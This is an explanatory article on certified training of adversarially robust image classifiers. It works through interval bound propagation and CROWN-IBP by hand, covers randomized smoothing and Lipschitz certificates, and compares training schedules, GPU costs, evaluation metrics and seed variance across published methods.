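# Training certifiably robust neural networks in fewer epochs

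## What certified training does and what one epoch costs

Certified training is a family of methods for producing neural networks whose predictions come with a proof that no alteration of the input below a stated size can change the class the network assigns to it. Ordinary training gives no such guarantee, and anyone with access to an ordinary image classifier can usually find an adversarial perturbation, an alteration too faint for a person to notice that makes the network misclassify the image. Certified training reduces this weakness, but the resulting networks are less accurate on unaltered inputs, and training them has often taken hundreds or thousands of epochs (passes over the whole training set).

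*On the Effectiveness of Interval Bound Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models* (Gowal, Dvijotham and colleagues, 2018) compares ordinary and certified training on CIFAR-10, a standard set of 50,000 training and 10,000 test images in ten classes. The ordinarily trained network classified 83.3% of the test images correctly, but none when an attack could shift every pixel value by up to 8 steps on the usual scale of 0 to 255. The certified network classified only 49.5% of the unaltered images correctly, but for 32.0% of the test set, Gowal and colleagues could prove that no shift of up to that size would cause an error.

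### Norms, radii and accuracies

The size of a perturbation, and so the meaning of a radius, depends on the norm used to measure it. The ℓ∞ norm is the largest change to any single number in the input. The ℓ2 norm is Euclidean length, the square root of the sum of the squared changes. A perturbation of (0.03, −0.04) therefore has ℓ∞ size 0.04 and ℓ2 size 0.05. The gap widens with the number of coordinates. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 numbers, and changing each of them by 8/255 gives an ℓ2 size of about 1.74.

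The perturbation radius, ε, is the size of the largest input change considered when training or testing a network. The certified radius of an input is a distance around it within which a proof rules out any change of prediction. Clean accuracy is the share of unaltered test inputs that the network classifies correctly. Certified accuracy at radius ε is the share that it classifies correctly and for which a proof of stability exists at that radius; verified error is 100% minus certified accuracy. Certified accuracy requires correctness as well as a certificate because a certificate shows only that a prediction is stable. Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026) point out in *Lipschitz Thinking* that a network can be confidently wrong and still have a valid certificate for that prediction. Certified accuracy is also a lower bound on true robust accuracy, since a prediction may be stable even if the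 available method cannot prove it.

### The training problem and its two approximations

Ordinary training looks for the weights θ that make the average loss L small, where the loss measures how far the network's output f(x) is from the correct label y. Robust training replaces the loss at each input by the worst loss that any allowed perturbation δ can cause:

minimise over θ the average, over the data (x, y), of max L(f(x + δ), y), where the maximum runs over all δ with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε.

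The outer minimisation is ordinary training, but the inner maximum is NP-hard to compute exactly for ReLU networks, the usual kind, in which each hidden neuron outputs max(0, h) (Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos, 2026, *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training*). Every practical method therefore approximates it.

An attack approximates the maximum loss from below. The usual attack, projected gradient descent (PGD), repeatedly moves the input a small step in the direction that raises the loss, pulling it back if it leaves the allowed radius. The loss it finds comes from a real perturbation, so it cannot exceed the maximum, but it can fall short. Gowal and colleagues show a handwritten "eight" that a small network still recognised after 200 PGD steps from each of 10 random starting points, although an exhaustive search at the same radius found a perturbation that made the network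 classify it as a "two".

A verifier approximates the maximum from above. For each wrong class it computes a number that the margin, the score of the correct class minus the score of the wrong one, cannot fall below. If all these numbers are positive, the prediction is proved stable. Feeding them into the loss in place of the actual margins gives a value at least as large as the true maximum. De Palma (2026), in *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers*, sets out the resulting bracket:

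loss at the attacked input ≤ worst-case loss ≤ loss computed from the verifier's bounds.

Adversarial training minimises the left-hand side. The resulting networks resist the attacks tried on them, but verifiers generally cannot certify them in reasonable time. The original form of certified training minimises the right-hand side, and several newer methods minimise a mixture of the two.

### One interval pass by hand

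The cheapest verifier is interval bound propagation (IBP), which passes a lower and an upper bound for every neuron through the network, layer by layer. For a linear layer with weights W and bias b it is convenient to describe each interval by its centre μ and its half-width r. The rules that Gowal and colleagues use are

new μ = Wμ + b and new r = |W|r,

where |W| contains the absolute values of the weights. At a ReLU, the rule is simply to apply max(0, ·) to each end of the interval.

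An example network has two inputs, two hidden neurons and two classes, A and B. The hidden neurons compute h₁ = x₁ + x₂ and h₂ = x₁ − x₂, and the ReLU turns these into z₁ and z₂. The class scores are A = z₁ + z₂ and B = 2z₂ + 0.7. The input is (0.6, 0.5), its correct class is A, and ε is 0.1 in the ℓ∞ norm.

The input intervals have centres 0.6 and 0.5 and half-widths 0.1. The hidden centres are therefore 1.1 and 0.1, and both hidden half-widths are 0.1 + 0.1 = 0.2, so h₁ lies in [0.9, 1.3] and h₂ in [−0.1, 0.3]. The ReLU does not change the first interval and cuts the second to [0, 0.3]. The margin A − B is z₁ − z₂ − 0.7. Its lower bound uses the smallest z₁ and the largest z₂, which gives 0.9 − 0.3 − 0.7 = −0.1, and its upper bound is 1.3 − 0 − 0.7 = 0.6.

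| Quantity | Value at the input | IBP interval | True range |
|---|---|---|---|
| h₁ | 1.1 | 0.9 to 1.3 | 0.9 to 1.3 |
| h₂ | 0.1 | −0.1 to 0.3 | −0.1 to 0.3 |
| z₁ | 1.1 | 0.9 to 1.3 | 0.9 to 1.3 |
| z₂ | 0.1 | 0 to 0.3 | 0 to 0.3 |
| A − B | 0.3 | −0.1 to 0.6 | 0.1 to 0.5 |

Every interval is exact through the hidden layer, but the bounds become loose when the output layer combines the two neurons. z₁ equals 0.9 only at the input (0.5, 0.4), where z₂ is 0.1, and z₂ equals 0.3 only at (0.7, 0.4), where z₁ is 1.1. No single input produces both extremes, but IBP can't rule out the combination because an interval doesn't record which inputs produce its endpoints. The true margin never drops below 0.1, so the prediction is stable, but IBP cannot prove it. On this input, IBP certifies only radii below 0.075, half the true limit of 0.15.

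Bounding A (0.9 to 1.6) and B (0.7 to 1.3) separately and then subtracting would give a looser lower bound of −0.4. Gowal and colleagues avoid this by merging the subtraction into the last layer's weights, as in the calculation above.

With the usual cross-entropy loss, which for two classes is ln(1 + e^(−margin)), the unaltered input has a loss of 0.554. An attack that lowers x₂ to 0.4 raises the loss to 0.644, the true worst case, and IBP gives an upper bound of 0.744. Certified training adjusts the weights to reduce this bound.

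Linear relaxation gives tighter bounds than IBP but takes more computation. It encloses each uncertain ReLU between straight lines, which preserves some of the dependence on the input. Here the line 0.75h₂ + 0.075 lies on or above z₂ over the whole interval for h₂. Substituting it for z₂ gives a margin of at least 0.25x₁ + 1.75x₂ − 0.775. The smallest value of this bound over the allowed inputs is 0.05, which is positive, so linear relaxation certifies the prediction that IBP could not.

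Training with tighter bounds has generally not produced better networks. De Palma attributes the advantage of looser relaxations to a smoother, more continuous loss. The network also adapts to the verifier during training. When Gowal and colleagues checked their trained CIFAR-10 network at 8/255 with IBP alone, the verified error was 68.44%, and a solver that needs far more computation lowered it only to 67.96%. At 2/255 the gap was larger, with 55.88% from IBP and 49.98% from the solver.

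### Two other kinds of certificate

Randomized smoothing builds a new classifier out of an existing one. It adds Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ to many copies of the input, runs the existing network on each and returns the majority class. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, proved that the majority class cannot change within the ℓ2 radius

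R = (σ/2)[Φ⁻¹(pA) − Φ⁻¹(pB)],

where pA is the probability of the most common class under noise, pB that of the runner-up, and Φ⁻¹ the inverse of the standard normal distribution function. With σ = 0.5, pA = 0.9 and pB = 0.1, R is 0.64; if the probabilities are 0.99 and 0.01, it is 1.16. Nobody can compute these probabilities exactly for a neural network, so in practice one samples and uses a lower bound for pA and an upper bound for pB. The guarantee is therefore probabilistic: it holds with a confidence that the user chooses, and higher confidence takes more samples. The method usually serves the ℓ2 norm, and it places no condition on the architecture of the existing network.

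A Lipschitz certificate uses a bound on how fast a network's scores can change. A network has Lipschitz constant L if moving the input by some distance moves the vector of scores by at most L times that distance. For the ℓ2 norm, the certified radius is the margin between the top two scores divided by (√2·L). The guarantee is deterministic, and once L is known, computing it takes a single forward pass. This certificate too is usually for the ℓ2 norm, although specialised ℓ∞ versions exist. The product of the layers' constants is a simple upper bound on L, but Brau and colleagues warn that it is typically far too pessimistic for ordinary networks. For the small network above, the product is about 3.24, which gives a certified ℓ2 radius of 0.3/(1.41 × 3.24), or 0.066, although the nearest change of class is 0.15 away. Lipschitz networks avoid this problem by building or training each layer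 to have a known, small constant, most often 1.

### The three phases of a radius schedule

Training with interval bounds usually starts below the target radius and increases ε gradually. With standard weight initialisation, the intervals widen from layer to layer, and the worst-case loss at full radius gives the optimiser little useful information. When Gowal and colleagues trained networks on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, at ε = 0.4 without this gradual increase, none exceeded 11.35% accuracy, which is the score for predicting "1" for every test image.

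The usual schedule therefore has three phases. In the clean phase, ε is 0, so every interval has zero width and the network trains as usual. In the ramp, ε rises gradually to its target. In the final phase, ε stays at the target while the learning rate, which scales each weight update, falls. Gowal and colleagues also change the loss during the ramp, moving from the clean loss alone towards either an equal mixture of the clean and worst-case losses or the worst-case loss alone.

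Such a schedule can be written as a sum. Shi, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *Fast Certified Robust Training with Short Warmup*, use 1+80+79 on CIFAR-10, meaning one clean epoch, 80 epochs of ramp and 79 at the target, 160 in all. The meaning of "warmup" varies between papers. Shi and colleagues use it for the clean phase and the ramp together, while De Palma and Kaulen and colleagues use it for the clean phase alone.

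### Epochs multiplied by seconds

Total training time is the number of epochs in each phase multiplied by the time per epoch, summed over the phases. Time per epoch varies a great deal between methods. An IBP pass needs two matrix multiplications per layer, one for the centres and one for the half-widths, so it takes about as much computation as two ordinary forward passes. PGD needs a forward and a backward pass for every step. On a small MNIST network, Gowal and colleagues measured 1.5 seconds per epoch for ordinary training, 3.5 for IBP and 8.5 for adversarial training with seven PGD steps. An earlier certified method based on linear relaxation took two minutes per epoch.

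Shi and colleagues timed the training of a seven-layer convolutional network on CIFAR-10 with one graphics card. An ordinary epoch took 30.0 seconds and an IBP epoch took 54.8. CROWN-IBP adds linear relaxation to IBP during the ramp, and its epochs took 78.5 seconds during the ramp and 54.8 at the target radius. The full 1+80+79 schedule takes about 2.4 hours with plain IBP and 3.0 with CROWN-IBP.

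A method can save time by needing fewer epochs or by making each epoch faster, so the number of epochs alone can mislead. De Palma trained networks on CIFAR-10 with CC-IBP, a loss that mixes attacks with interval bounds. At 2/255, 160 epochs with an eight-step attack took 15,680 seconds. At 8/255, 260 epochs with a single-step attack took 16,000 seconds, about five minutes longer despite the 100 extra epochs.

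## Stating the target and counting the cost

Counting the epochs a method needs requires first defining the training target. A testable target includes the norm and radius r, a minimum certified accuracy a, a minimum clean accuracy c, and the verifier used for certification. For example, a target for CIFAR-10 could be at least 33% certified accuracy at ℓ∞ radius 8/255 and at least 45% clean accuracy, with IBP as the verifier. Without the minimum clean accuracy, a method could meet the target by sacrificing accuracy on ordinary images.

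A method's epochs-to-target is the smallest total number of epochs, planned in advance, for which complete training runs meet the target on average over random seeds. A seed is the number that determines a run's random choices, such as the initial weights and the order of the images.

The choice of verifier can change the result more than the choice of training method. In *CTBENCH*, Mao, Balauca and Vechev (2025) retrained the main interval-based methods under common conditions, including SABR and MTL-IBP, whose training losses mix attacks with interval bounds. They then checked the CIFAR-10 networks for radius 2/255 with three verifiers. MN-BaB, which needs the most computation, is a complete verifier, meaning that it can decide whether any input is robust if given enough time. It does this by splitting the problem into cases. Mao and colleagues allowed it 1,000 seconds per image.

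| Training method | Clean accuracy | Certified by IBP | Certified by CROWN-IBP | Certified by MN-BaB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBP | 67.49% | 54.22% | 54.57% | 55.99% |
| SABR | 77.86% | 12.12% | 44.79% | 63.61% |
| MTL-IBP | 78.82% | 0.62% | 23.31% | 64.41% |

MTL-IBP ranks first under MN-BaB and last under either of the verifiers that need less compute. It can meet a target of 60% certified accuracy at this radius only if the user has enough compute to run complete verification.

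### Why the average certified radius answers a different question

Papers on randomized smoothing often summarise a network by its average certified radius (ACR), the mean certified radius over the test set, with misclassified inputs counted as zero. ACR equals the area under the curve of certified accuracy against radius. A target concerns certified accuracy at one radius, and a network with a higher ACR than another can still have lower certified accuracy at that radius.

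Sun, Mao and colleagues (2024), in *Average Certified Radius is a Poor Metric for Randomized Smoothing*, call for the field to abandon ACR. They prove that a classifier that gives every input the same label can have an arbitrarily large ACR if certification uses enough noisy samples. Their example has two equally common classes and noise of standard deviation σ = 1. The constant classifier is right on half the inputs. A second classifier is right on all inputs and gives the correct class on 90% of each input's noisy copies.

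| Noisy samples per input | ACR, constant classifier | ACR, second classifier |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.565 | 0.544 |
| 100 | 0.750 | 0.756 |
| 200 | 0.913 | 0.909 |

With more than 200 samples, the constant classifier always has the higher ACR. With the usual 100,000 samples, its ACR is about 1.9, while the second classifier's cannot exceed 1.28. Certified accuracy at radius 1 ranks them sensibly, at 50% for the constant classifier and 100% for the other.

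This happens because the smoothing certificate grows very steeply as the probability pA of the top class approaches 1. Raising pA from 0.99 to 0.999 on an easy input adds as much to ACR as raising it from 0 to 0.76 on a hard one. Sun and colleagues found that training methods with a high ACR favour easy inputs. On CIFAR-10 with σ = 0.5, plain training on noisy images had an ACR of 0.56, and easy inputs produced gradients 0.45 times as large as those from hard inputs. For CAT-RS, which had the highest ACR in that comparison (0.76), the ratio was 4.28. Sun and colleagues then set a new record for ACR on CIFAR-10 with a modified version of plain noise training that, among other changes, discards hard images partway through.

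Sun and colleagues count seven papers, out of ten from 2020 to 2024 that claimed the best results with their own models, that relied on ACR without improving certified accuracy at every radius. They recommend reporting the distribution of pA over the test set instead, because certified accuracy at any radius can be calculated from it. With σ = 0.5, for example, certified accuracy at radius 0.5 is the share of inputs whose correct class has a pA of at least 0.84.

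### Why a checkpoint from a long run misleads

The planned length of a run determines both the radius ramp and the learning-rate cuts, so epochs-to-target cannot be estimated from one long run by saving the network at intervals and noting when it first meets the target.

At epoch 70, the two CIFAR-10 schedules of Shi and colleagues are at different stages of training. In their 160-epoch run (1+80+79), ε is still rising and the learning rate is at its initial value, since the cuts come at epochs 120 and 140. In their 70-epoch run (1+20+49), ε reaches the target after epoch 21, and the learning rate is divided by five at epoch 50 and again at epoch 60. The shorter run has therefore finished by epoch 70, after 49 epochs at the full radius, while a checkpoint taken from the longer run at that point has had no epochs at the full radius.

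The training log can also mislead in the opposite direction. During the ramp, it usually shows the verified error at the current ε, which is easier to withstand than the target. In a run that Shi and colleagues show on TinyImageNet, a set of small images in 200 classes, the verified error rises during the ramp because ε is growing.

A fair test of a short run therefore needs a separate run with its own schedule. Shi and colleagues trained their improved IBP method for 70 and 160 epochs. At 8/255, the 70-epoch runs averaged 31.2% certified and 43.4% clean accuracy, and the 160-epoch runs averaged 34.4% and 48.3%. Only the longer schedule meets the example target of 33% certified and 45% clean accuracy, so the number of epochs needed probably lies between 71 and 160. They also shortened the schedule of a rival method, the ℓ∞-distance network, in proportion from 800 epochs to 160, and its verified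 error rose from 64.90% to 68.44%.

Papers rarely report enough training lengths to plot accuracy against planned epochs. Shi and colleagues report two for CIFAR-10 and one each for MNIST and TinyImageNet. Mao and colleagues use one for each combination of dataset and perturbation radius, as do Kaulen and colleagues. Published results can therefore usually show that a given number of epochs is enough, but not whether fewer would also be enough.

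### The cost of one run and of the whole project

In symbols, the training time of one run is

T = n₀s₀ + n₁s₁ + n₂s₂,

where n is the number of epochs and s the seconds per epoch in the clean phase (0), the ramp (1) and the final phase (2). If the run uses several graphics cards, T is multiplied by their number.

For the 160-epoch run of Shi and colleagues on one RTX 2080 Ti card, the phases took 64.0, 64.0 and 54.8 seconds per epoch. The clean phase is as slow as the ramp because their regularisers need interval bounds from the start. The sum is

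1 × 64.0 + 80 × 64.0 + 79 × 54.8 = 64 + 5,120 + 4,329 = 9,513 seconds,

or about 2.6 hours. At the same speeds, the 70-epoch run would take 4,029 seconds, or 1.1 hours.

A project usually costs far more than one run. Its full cost is

(tuning runs + final runs) × T + teacher training + verification.

Tuning often takes more GPU time than anything else. Shi and colleagues tuned a single setting, the weight of their regularisers, by trying five values with five repeats each. Those 25 runs would take about 66 hours at the speed above. Kaulen and colleagues tried 300 configurations of each method on each benchmark. At 8/255 on CIFAR-10, their search took 159 hours for IBP and 340 for MTL-IBP on an H100, which is much faster than a 2080 Ti. On a 2080 Ti, 300 runs of the Shi schedule would take 33 days.

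Some methods train a student network with the help of a teacher, a network trained beforehand. The teacher's training belongs in the total unless a suitable teacher already exists, and it can take longer than the student's. At 2/255, Mao and colleagues needed 28,000 seconds to train a network against PGD attacks, the usual way to make a robust teacher, and 12,000 seconds to train one with IBP.

Verification with IBP takes almost no time, but complete verification can take much longer than training. Mao and colleagues spent 12,000 seconds training one IBP network and 130,000 verifying it. For MTL-IBP at the same radius, training took 36,000 seconds and verification took 270,000. Halving the number of epochs would have reduced the combined time by only about 4% for IBP and 6% for MTL-IBP. On TinyImageNet at 1/255, however, MTL-IBP needed 150,000 seconds for training and only 5,100 for verification,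 so halving the epochs would reduce the combined time by nearly half.

### Variation between seeds and the number of repeats

Two runs that differ only in their seed give different certified accuracies, so a small gain may be luck. In *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds*, Le and Cao (2026) trained ten small residual networks on MNIST and ten to detect frost in images of the surface of Mars, varying only the seed within each group. Training stopped when test accuracy reached 99.4% on MNIST or 84% on the Mars images. They then checked each network on 100 test images with α,β-CROWN, a leading complete verifier, allowing five minutes per image.

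The MNIST networks had nearly identical clean accuracies, with a standard deviation of 0.057 percentage points, but their certified accuracy at radius 0.007 averaged 54.3% with a standard deviation of 28.9 points. On the Mars images, the largest standard deviation was 11.8 points. Le and Cao compare these figures with the gains claimed in 11 papers on certified robustness, none of which reported confidence intervals. The largest claimed gain was 9.85 points.

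That comparison is weaker than it looks, because Le and Cao trained their networks with the ordinary cross-entropy loss, which does not favor networks that are easy to certify. How certifiable a network turns out is therefore largely a matter of chance. The sample was also only 100 images, which could produce a standard deviation of up to 5 points even if all ten networks were equally robust overall. Most of the Mars figures are close to that, at 4.9 to 6.3, but the MNIST result is far above it.

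Networks with certified training vary much less. Mao and colleagues ran six methods with three seeds each on five benchmarks and found standard deviations in certified accuracy between 0.03 and 0.68 points. The five 160-epoch runs of Shi and colleagues had a standard deviation of 0.32.

These figures make it possible to estimate how many repeats a claimed gain needs. If two methods each have a standard deviation of s and their true averages differ by d, then a standard test at the 5% level will detect the difference four times out of five with about

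n = 16(s/d)² + 1

runs of each method. With s = 0.3, a gain of 1 point needs three runs per method, a gain of half a point needs seven, and a gain of 0.3 points needs 17. With s = 0.7, even half a point needs about 32.

Shi and colleagues report a 1.43-point improvement over plain IBP at 160 epochs, and their five runs of each method are easily enough to establish it. At 2/255, Mao and colleagues measured 64.00% for MTL-IBP and 63.62% for SABR over three seeds, but establishing a gap that small would take about 11 runs of each.

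Reporting only the best run biases results upward. According to Mao and colleagues, earlier papers on certified training ran three seeds and published the best result. On average, the best of three lies 0.85 standard deviations above the mean. Shi and colleagues report both the best and the average. At 8/255, their best run certified 34.97% of the test images and their average was 34.42%, so they would meet a target of 34.5% with the best run but not with the average.

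### Comparing whole trade-offs

Most methods have settings that trade clean accuracy for certified accuracy, so a single result shows only one of a method's possible trade-offs. Kaulen and colleagues instead compare methods by their Pareto fronts. A configuration is on the front if no other configuration tried is at least as good on both accuracies and better on one. A method meets a target if its front has a point with clean accuracy of at least c and certified accuracy of at least a.

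Kaulen and colleagues fix the total number of epochs and search over nearly everything else. This includes the lengths of the clean phase and the ramp, the optimiser, the learning rate and its cuts, the strength of the regularisers, how far the training radius exceeds the test radius (up to a factor of 2), and each method's own settings, such as the weight MTL-IBP gives to interval bounds. After ten random trials, a statistical model predicts both accuracies for untried configurations, and the search picks the one expected to extend the front most. Each search has 100 trials, and Kaulen and colleagues merge the results of three searches with different seeds.

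Complete verification of all 300 networks would take too much compute, so the search uses a faster proxy. It tries IBP first, then CROWN-IBP on the images still unproved, and then CROWN, a tighter linear relaxation, on any that remain. α,β-CROWN then checks only the networks on the resulting front, and only one from each group of nearly identical networks.

The proxy works well at 8/255, where its ranking of the networks on each front correlated at 0.84 to 1 with the ranking from complete verification. At 2/255, the correlation for MTL-IBP was only 0.33 across ten networks, so the search may have missed good configurations for the methods that depend most on complete verification.

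The fronts show that one tuned configuration can give a misleading picture of a method. For CROWN-IBP at 8/255, Mao and colleagues had reported 48.25% clean and 32.59% certified accuracy. Someone who needed 55% and 33% would have ruled the method out, yet its front includes a network with 55.11% and 33.77%. The plain IBP networks, all trained for 260 epochs, range from 62.20% clean and 28.33% certified accuracy to 50.98% and 35.35%. The leading method also changes along the combined front.

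The fronts are biased towards optimistic results because Kaulen and colleagues chose settings on the test set, as is common. When they repeated the CIFAR-10 search with a fifth of the training images set aside for tuning, the results were worse at almost every point, although the smaller training set could explain part of the drop. They also ran each configuration only once during the search, so a configuration could reach the front by luck. They treat differences from earlier results as significant if they exceed 0.5 points, the largest standard deviation they saw over three seeds. This threshold is lenient, because with a standard deviation of 0.5, two equally good configurations would differ by more than 0.5 points in about half of all single-run comparisons.

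Because the total number of epochs is fixed, these fronts show what 160 or 260 epochs can achieve. Finding out how few epochs would be enough would take a new search at each length. Kaulen and colleagues found two ways to reduce the computation such searches need. Running half the trials often gave a good approximation of the front. Cutting the verifier's time limit from 1,000 to 100 seconds per image left the CIFAR-10 fronts almost unchanged, and for MTL-IBP at 2/255 it reduced verification time from 1,311 hours to 208.

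## Epochs needed by the interval and linear-relaxation methods

Between 2018 and 2021, the published training length for CIFAR-10 at ε = 8/255 fell from 3,200 epochs to 160, and verified error fell slightly. Gowal and colleagues trained for 3,200 epochs with plain IBP. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2019) introduced CROWN-IBP in *Towards Stable and Efficient Training of Verifiably Robust Neural Networks* and also trained for 3,200 epochs. Xu, Shi and colleagues (2020) used loss fusion to reduce the computation CROWN-IBP needs in *Automatic Perturbation Analysis for Scalable Certified Robustness and Beyond*, and trained for 2,000 epochs.

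The table below adds two approaches whose results Shi and colleagues list beside their own. Balunovic and Vechev (2020) trained the network layer by layer, combining certified with adversarial training. Lyu and colleagues (2021) replaced the ReLU with ParamRamp, an activation function with adjustable parameters. Clean error is 100% minus clean accuracy, and a dash means that Shi and colleagues do not give the figure.

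| Method | Epochs | GPU-hours | Clean error | Verified error | Verifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain IBP (2018) | 3,200 | 45 | 50.51% | 68.44% | IBP |
| CROWN-IBP | 3,200 | 101 | 54.02% | 66.94% | IBP |
| CROWN-IBP with loss fusion | 2,000 | 58 | 53.71% | 66.62% | IBP |
| Layer-by-layer training | 800 | – | 48.3% | 72.5% | – |
| IBP with ParamRamp | 3,200 | 49 | 55.28% | 67.09% | Linear relaxation |
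| CROWN-IBP with ParamRamp | 3,200 | 153 | 51.94% | 65.08% | Linear relaxation |
| Shi and colleagues' improved IBP | 160 | 2.6 | 51.72% | 65.58% | IBP |

GPU-hours are running time multiplied by the number of GPUs, which were not all the same model. The last row is an average over five runs, while the others are single results.

Gowal and colleagues told Zhang and colleagues that reaching the 68.44% in the first row required adding an adversarial loss to plain IBP, and that the verified error without this loss was 73.52%. When Zhang and colleagues reran plain IBP for 3,200 epochs with a slightly different schedule, their best result was 70.81%.

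On TinyImageNet at 1/255, Xu and colleagues' best network had a verified error of 84.14% and a clean error of 72.18% after 800 epochs. Shi and colleagues reduced the verified error to 82.36% in 80 epochs, but their clean error was higher, at 74.29%.

### How CROWN-IBP works

Interval bounds are loosest early in training, before the weights have adapted to them. CROWN-IBP therefore uses a tighter bound on the margin at the start of the ramp and moves gradually to the IBP bound. The calculation for each batch has five steps.

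1. An ordinary IBP pass gives a lower bound l and an upper bound u for the input h of every ReLU.
2. Two straight lines enclose each ReLU whose state is uncertain, meaning that l is negative and u positive. The upper line joins the points (l, 0) and (u, u), so its slope is u/(u − l). The lower line is h itself if u is greater than |l|, and 0 otherwise. ReLUs that are always on or always off need no approximation.
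3. Starting from the margin and moving backwards, the method replaces each ReLU with its lower line where its coefficient is positive and with its upper line where it is negative. It then multiplies by the weights of the preceding layer and repeats this until it reaches the input. The result is a linear function of the input that never exceeds the true margin.
4. The smallest value of this function over the allowed inputs is the new bound. To find it, each input coordinate takes its lowest value if its coefficient is positive and its highest if it is negative.
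5. The loss uses (1 − β) times the IBP bound plus β times the new bound. Over the ramp, β falls from 1 to 0, so the final phase is pure IBP training.

For the earlier two-neuron network, IBP gave a lower bound of −0.1 on the margin, and steps 2 to 4 give a linear-relaxation lower bound of 0.05. Halfway through the ramp, β is 0.5, so the loss uses their average, −0.025. Any such mixture is a valid lower bound because both bounds are valid.

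Most of the saving comes from the first step. CROWN, the verifier the method builds on, runs a backward calculation for every hidden neuron to get tight values of l and u. With L layers of n neurons, this takes roughly L × n times as long as a forward pass. CROWN-IBP runs the backward calculation only for the margins, so the factor is about the number of classes, which is ten for CIFAR-10. Over a complete run the factor is lower, because only the ramp needs the backward calculation. Zhang and colleagues found that complete runs took 1.5 to 3.5 times as long as IBP.

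Starting with tighter bounds also made training more reliable. Zhang and colleagues trained eight medium-sized networks for 200 epochs at 8/255. With the worst-case loss alone, the median verified error was 73.23% for IBP and 71.61% for CROWN-IBP. When they kept the clean loss at half weight until the end of training, one IBP run failed, with a verified error of 97.93%. The worst CROWN-IBP network reached 76.66%.

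### Loss fusion

CROWN-IBP carries a separate set of coefficients backwards for each class. The computation is manageable with ten classes, but there is much more of it with TinyImageNet's 200 or ImageNet's 1,000. Loss fusion avoids the separate sets by bounding the loss directly instead of bounding every margin first.

The cross-entropy loss can be written as ln S, where S is the sum of e^(−m) over all classes and m is the margin of the correct class over each class. The correct class has a margin of 0 over itself, so it contributes 1 to S. Xu and colleagues treat S as the network's output. Because S is a single number, one backward calculation is enough, however many classes there are. The only addition needed is a straight line above the curve e^(−m). The line joining the curve's two endpoints works because the curve bends upwards.

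In the two-neuron network, IBP bounds the margin between −0.1 and 0.6, so the line runs from 1.105 down to 0.549. Linear relaxation gives a lower bound of 0.05 on the margin. The line's height there is 0.986, so the loss is at most ln(1 + 0.986) = 0.686. The bound is 0.668 for CROWN-IBP without fusion and 0.744 for IBP, and the true worst-case loss is 0.644. Fusion takes less computation here but gives up part of the improvement over IBP.

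Xu and colleagues proved that fusion gives a bound at least as tight as the usual one if both start from the same margin intervals. They also note that the intervals usually differ in practice, because the fused version takes its own from IBP. The resulting loss of tightness can raise verified error considerably. In a version of CROWN-IBP that never switches to IBP, Shi and colleagues measured 43.61% at 2/255 without fusion and 60.44% with it.

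Fusion makes CROWN-IBP epochs much shorter. On CIFAR-10 with four GTX 1080 Ti cards, Xu and colleagues measured 11.9 seconds per epoch for ordinary training of a seven-layer network, 22.2 for IBP, 56.1 for CROWN-IBP and 33.4 for CROWN-IBP with fusion. On TinyImageNet, CROWN-IBP without fusion could fit only 12 images in memory at a time and took 4,344 seconds per epoch, compared with 98 seconds with fusion.

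### The cost of older relaxations and an attempt to undercut IBP

Earlier certified training used linear relaxation at every layer. The best-known version is the convex adversarial polytope (Wong and Kolter, 2018). Zhang and colleagues timed it on one RTX 2080 Ti, using random projections to speed it up by estimating some of the quantities it needs.

| Network | IBP | CROWN-IBP | Convex adversarial polytope |
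|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest MNIST network | 245 s | 371 s | 1,708 s |
| Wide MNIST network | 1,032 s | 3,649 s | 160,794 s |
| Medium CIFAR-10 network | 1,407 s | 4,137 s | 51,145 s |

On the wide MNIST network, a run that took 17 minutes with IBP took almost 45 hours with the older method. The older method was too slow for long schedules, and IBP made it possible to train for thousands of epochs.

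*Fast Training of Provably Robust Neural Networks by SingleProp* (Boopathy, Weng and colleagues, 2021) introduced a method intended to use less computation per training step than IBP. SingleProp computes its bounds with one extra forward pass instead of IBP's two. It assumes that each interval is centred on the neuron's ordinary value, which the normal forward pass has already computed, so it only needs to calculate the half-width. The resulting intervals are approximate and cannot certify robustness, but a separate verifier can check the network after training.

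Training became about twice as fast, but the networks were less accurate. On a large CIFAR-10 network, an epoch took 21.6 seconds instead of 43.7. After 350 epochs, certified accuracy at 8/255 was 21.94%, compared with 25.68% for IBP, and clean accuracy was 44.36%, compared with 46.80%. On a small network, certified accuracy was only 1.5 points lower. Neither network's certified accuracy comes close to the 34.4% that Shi and colleagues reached in 160 epochs, so shortening IBP's schedule has worked better than replacing its bounds with ones that take less computation.

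### Why looser bounds train better

Jovanović, Balunović and colleagues (2021), in *On the Paradox of Certified Training*, trained the same MNIST network with several relaxations and measured certified accuracy at radius 0.3. They also measured each relaxation's tightness on an ordinarily trained network, using the area under the curve of certified accuracy against radius.

| Relaxation used in training | Tightness | Certified accuracy after training |
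|---|---|---|
| IBP | 0.73 | 86.8% |
| hBox | 1.76 | 83.7% |
| CROWN-IBP without the switch to IBP | 2.15 | 75.4% |
| DeepZ | 3.00 | 69.8% |
| CROWN | 3.36 | 70.2% |

DeepZ is equivalent to the convex adversarial polytope. The hBox relaxation uses interval bounds only for uncertain ReLUs and tracks the dependence on the input elsewhere.

Good weights exist for the tighter relaxations, despite these results. hBox's bounds are always tighter than IBP's, so hBox certifies every input that IBP certifies on the same network. The best possible weights for IBP would therefore score at least as well under hBox. Jovanović and colleagues state this as a theorem for any pair of relaxations in which one is strictly tighter. Since hBox training still did worse, the optimiser must have failed to find those weights. Jovanović and colleagues attribute this failure to two properties of the loss.

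One problem is that bounds from linear relaxations can change discontinuously with the weights. Suppose that the input h of a ReLU lies between −0.2 and u. If u is just below 0.2, CROWN uses 0 as the lower line. If u is just above 0.2, it uses h, which can be as low as −0.2. An arbitrarily small change in the weights can thus move the lower bound on this neuron by 0.2, and the gradient does not reflect this jump. CROWN-IBP and hBox bounds can also jump, while IBP bounds always change continuously with the weights.

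The other property is sensitivity, which means that the loss curves sharply as the weights change. A gradient step relies on the loss being nearly linear over a short distance, and sharp curvature shortens that distance. Linear relaxation multiplies slopes such as u/(u − l) from many layers, each of which depends on the weights. Jovanović and colleagues tried modifying the relaxations to remove the unfavourable properties, but improving one often made another worse.

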